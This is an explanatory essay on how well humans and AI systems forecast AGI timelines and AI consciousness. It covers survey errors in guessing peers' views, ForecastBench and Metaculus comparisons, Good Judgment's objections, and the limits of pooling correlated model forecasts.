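Two surveys about AI consciousness suggest that such misjudgments are common. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists a similar question in February and March 2025. They asked about "digital minds", meaning computer systems of any kind with subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

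Both surveys also asked people to guess the median answer in their own group.

| Group | Forecast | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | By 2034 | 44% | 25% |
| American public, 2024 | By 2034 | 44% | 30% |
| AI research and policy experts, 2025 | By 2040 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers, 2025 | By 2040 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics, 2025 | By 2040 | 33% | 35% |
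| Professional forecasters, 2025 | By 2040 | 30% | 15% |

The AI researchers in 2024 thought their colleagues expected conscious AI sooner than those colleagues actually did, while the AI experts in 2025 thought their colleagues expected it later than they did. Applying the logic of the surprisingly popular rule would favor a later date based on the 2024 result and an earlier one based on the 2025 result. The 2025 groups included only 18 AI experts and seven forecasters, and people who expect digital minds soon may have been especially likely to take part.

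The question format also mattered. When Dreksler and colleagues asked other researchers for the year by which their peers saw a 50% chance, the median guess was 2050, which was correct. The researchers may have known their peers' views, or 2050 may just be a natural round number to give for both questions.

These errors are a problem for panel-judged questions. If a system appears that could reasonably count as AGI, a panelist who expects 60% of the panel to accept it will predict that the majority test is met. If only 42% accept it, the question stays open, even though the panelist may have predicted the technology perfectly. This matters most for borderline systems, since colleagues' verdicts should be much easier to guess if AI is already doing nearly everyone's job. LEAP's published results also give its panelists more information than the respondents in these two surveys had.

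Rewarding people for guessing their peers' answers also doesn't reliably identify better forecasters of AI. Caviola and Saad based part of participants' pay on these guesses and checked whether the best guessers held different views. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They point out that a good guesser may simply have known who else was taking the survey.

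### Months of paid argument

According to the organizers' 2023 report, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament converged very little after months of debate, even though the tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. They disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' final median for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

Those figures measure risk, not timing. The superforecasters did raise their MATH forecasts during the tournament, but this may have been due more to the news about Minerva than to the experts.

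Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites randomized trials in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals. Those trials used geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within months, so team members could learn from the results whose arguments deserved attention. People debating extinction by 2100 don't get that feedback. Agreement also would not have guaranteed a better forecast, because the combined forecast would have been less accurate if the experts had conceded on AI benchmarks.

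### Pooling AI forecasts

A language model's forecasts for the same question vary between runs because each run may find different articles or start from a different base rate. Developers therefore combine the forecasts from many runs, much as pollsters combine people's answers.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs further searches to settle them before giving its own figure. A statistical correction pushes that figure away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. Averaging the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number without doing more research did substantially worse than the average because it gave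 too much weight to outliers.

The 2024 "silicon crowd" study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues was an early test of pooled models. The median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Metaculus (2026) also notes criticism that later information may have leaked into the test. The models used are now obsolete, and newer systems have had harder tests.

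| Humans compared with AI | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public, ForecastBench | Year to October 2025 | Fell from 2nd to 22nd place |
| Ten Metaculus professionals, pooled | January–April 2026 | Slightly ahead of ten pooled bots; not significant |
| Metaculus community prediction | May 2026 | Best standard models close behind |
| Superforecasters' median from 2024, ForecastBench | July 2026 | Several AI systems about level |
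| Entrants in the Metaculus Cup | Summer 2026 | AI systems came 1st, 2nd and 5th |

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports the public's fall in the ranking, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the July result. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

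The change at Metaculus was faster. Its score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the professionals did. In early 2026 the average was −1.25 on 99 questions, or about 1% lower. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places.

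Hindustan Times reported the Metaculus Cup results in September 2026. Two months earlier, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

LEAP's panelists had also expected slower progress. In a wave published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a straight line and projected parity for November 2026. Parity is slightly easier than beating them, but this projection came much closer than any of the three groups' median forecasts.

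### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's objections deserve an answer, even though it has a commercial interest in showing that superforecasters are still better than AI. It sells their forecasts to governments, companies and nonprofits.

Its main criticism is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores statistically for difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026.

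Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to data helps AI more than judgment does. One system may also beat the human score by luck because so many enter.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters in August 2026 and found none that clearly beat the market price shown to it. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the market price either. Market-based questions therefore provide little evidence that AI systems or superforecasters add much information beyond the price.

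In July, Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true of the four contests through mid-2025, but not of the one in early 2026. AI seems to have about caught up with individual top forecasters on short questions, but it is less clear how it compares with a well-run human team.

### Whether more models means more judgments

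Pooling runs of one model removes the random differences between them, but not a mistake the model learned from its training text. Different companies' models may share that mistake, since they were trained on much of the same internet text. Bots in Metaculus's contest also often use the same model. The ten highest-placed independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

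Metaculus found that a team of two bots beat the best single bot. Teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Correlated errors would explain why the gains stopped at two bots. The later decline probably occurred because Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new one tended to be weaker. Some developers include a model whose errors differ from the others', even if it is less accurate on its own.

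Agreement between AI forecasters can therefore be weaker evidence than it appears. Astral Codex Ten asked the systems of two companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three estimates may be right, but they could also be based on the same pessimistic articles about cold vaccines.

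Adding an AI forecast can still make a human crowd's forecast more accurate. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone, so the system's errors must have differed somewhat from the traders'. Combining forecasts this way is less likely to help with AGI dates, because the models have probably read the Metaculus forecasts, the AI Impacts surveys and years of arguments about both.

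### From months to decades

AI forecasters have earned their reputation on short-term questions. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far skew toward the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this properly.

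Much of AI forecasters' advantage comes from doing research quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Amharic election results from Ethiopian government documents. Fast research helps less with predicting when AGI will arrive, because people mostly disagree about how to interpret evidence they already share.

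Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling a model to assume fast timelines doesn't help, because the model then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what fast progress would imply. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Many AGI forecasts are conditional, for example on nobody deliberately slowing development.

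In principle, AI offers a way to test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2000, ask it about the next 25 years and score its answers the same day. Telling a current model to ignore later events doesn't give the same result. Metaculus cites a study in which models told to disregard outcomes in their training data scored very differently from models whose training data didn't include them. A model trained only on old text would have much less to learn from than today's models, so a poor score might show only that the model was weak.
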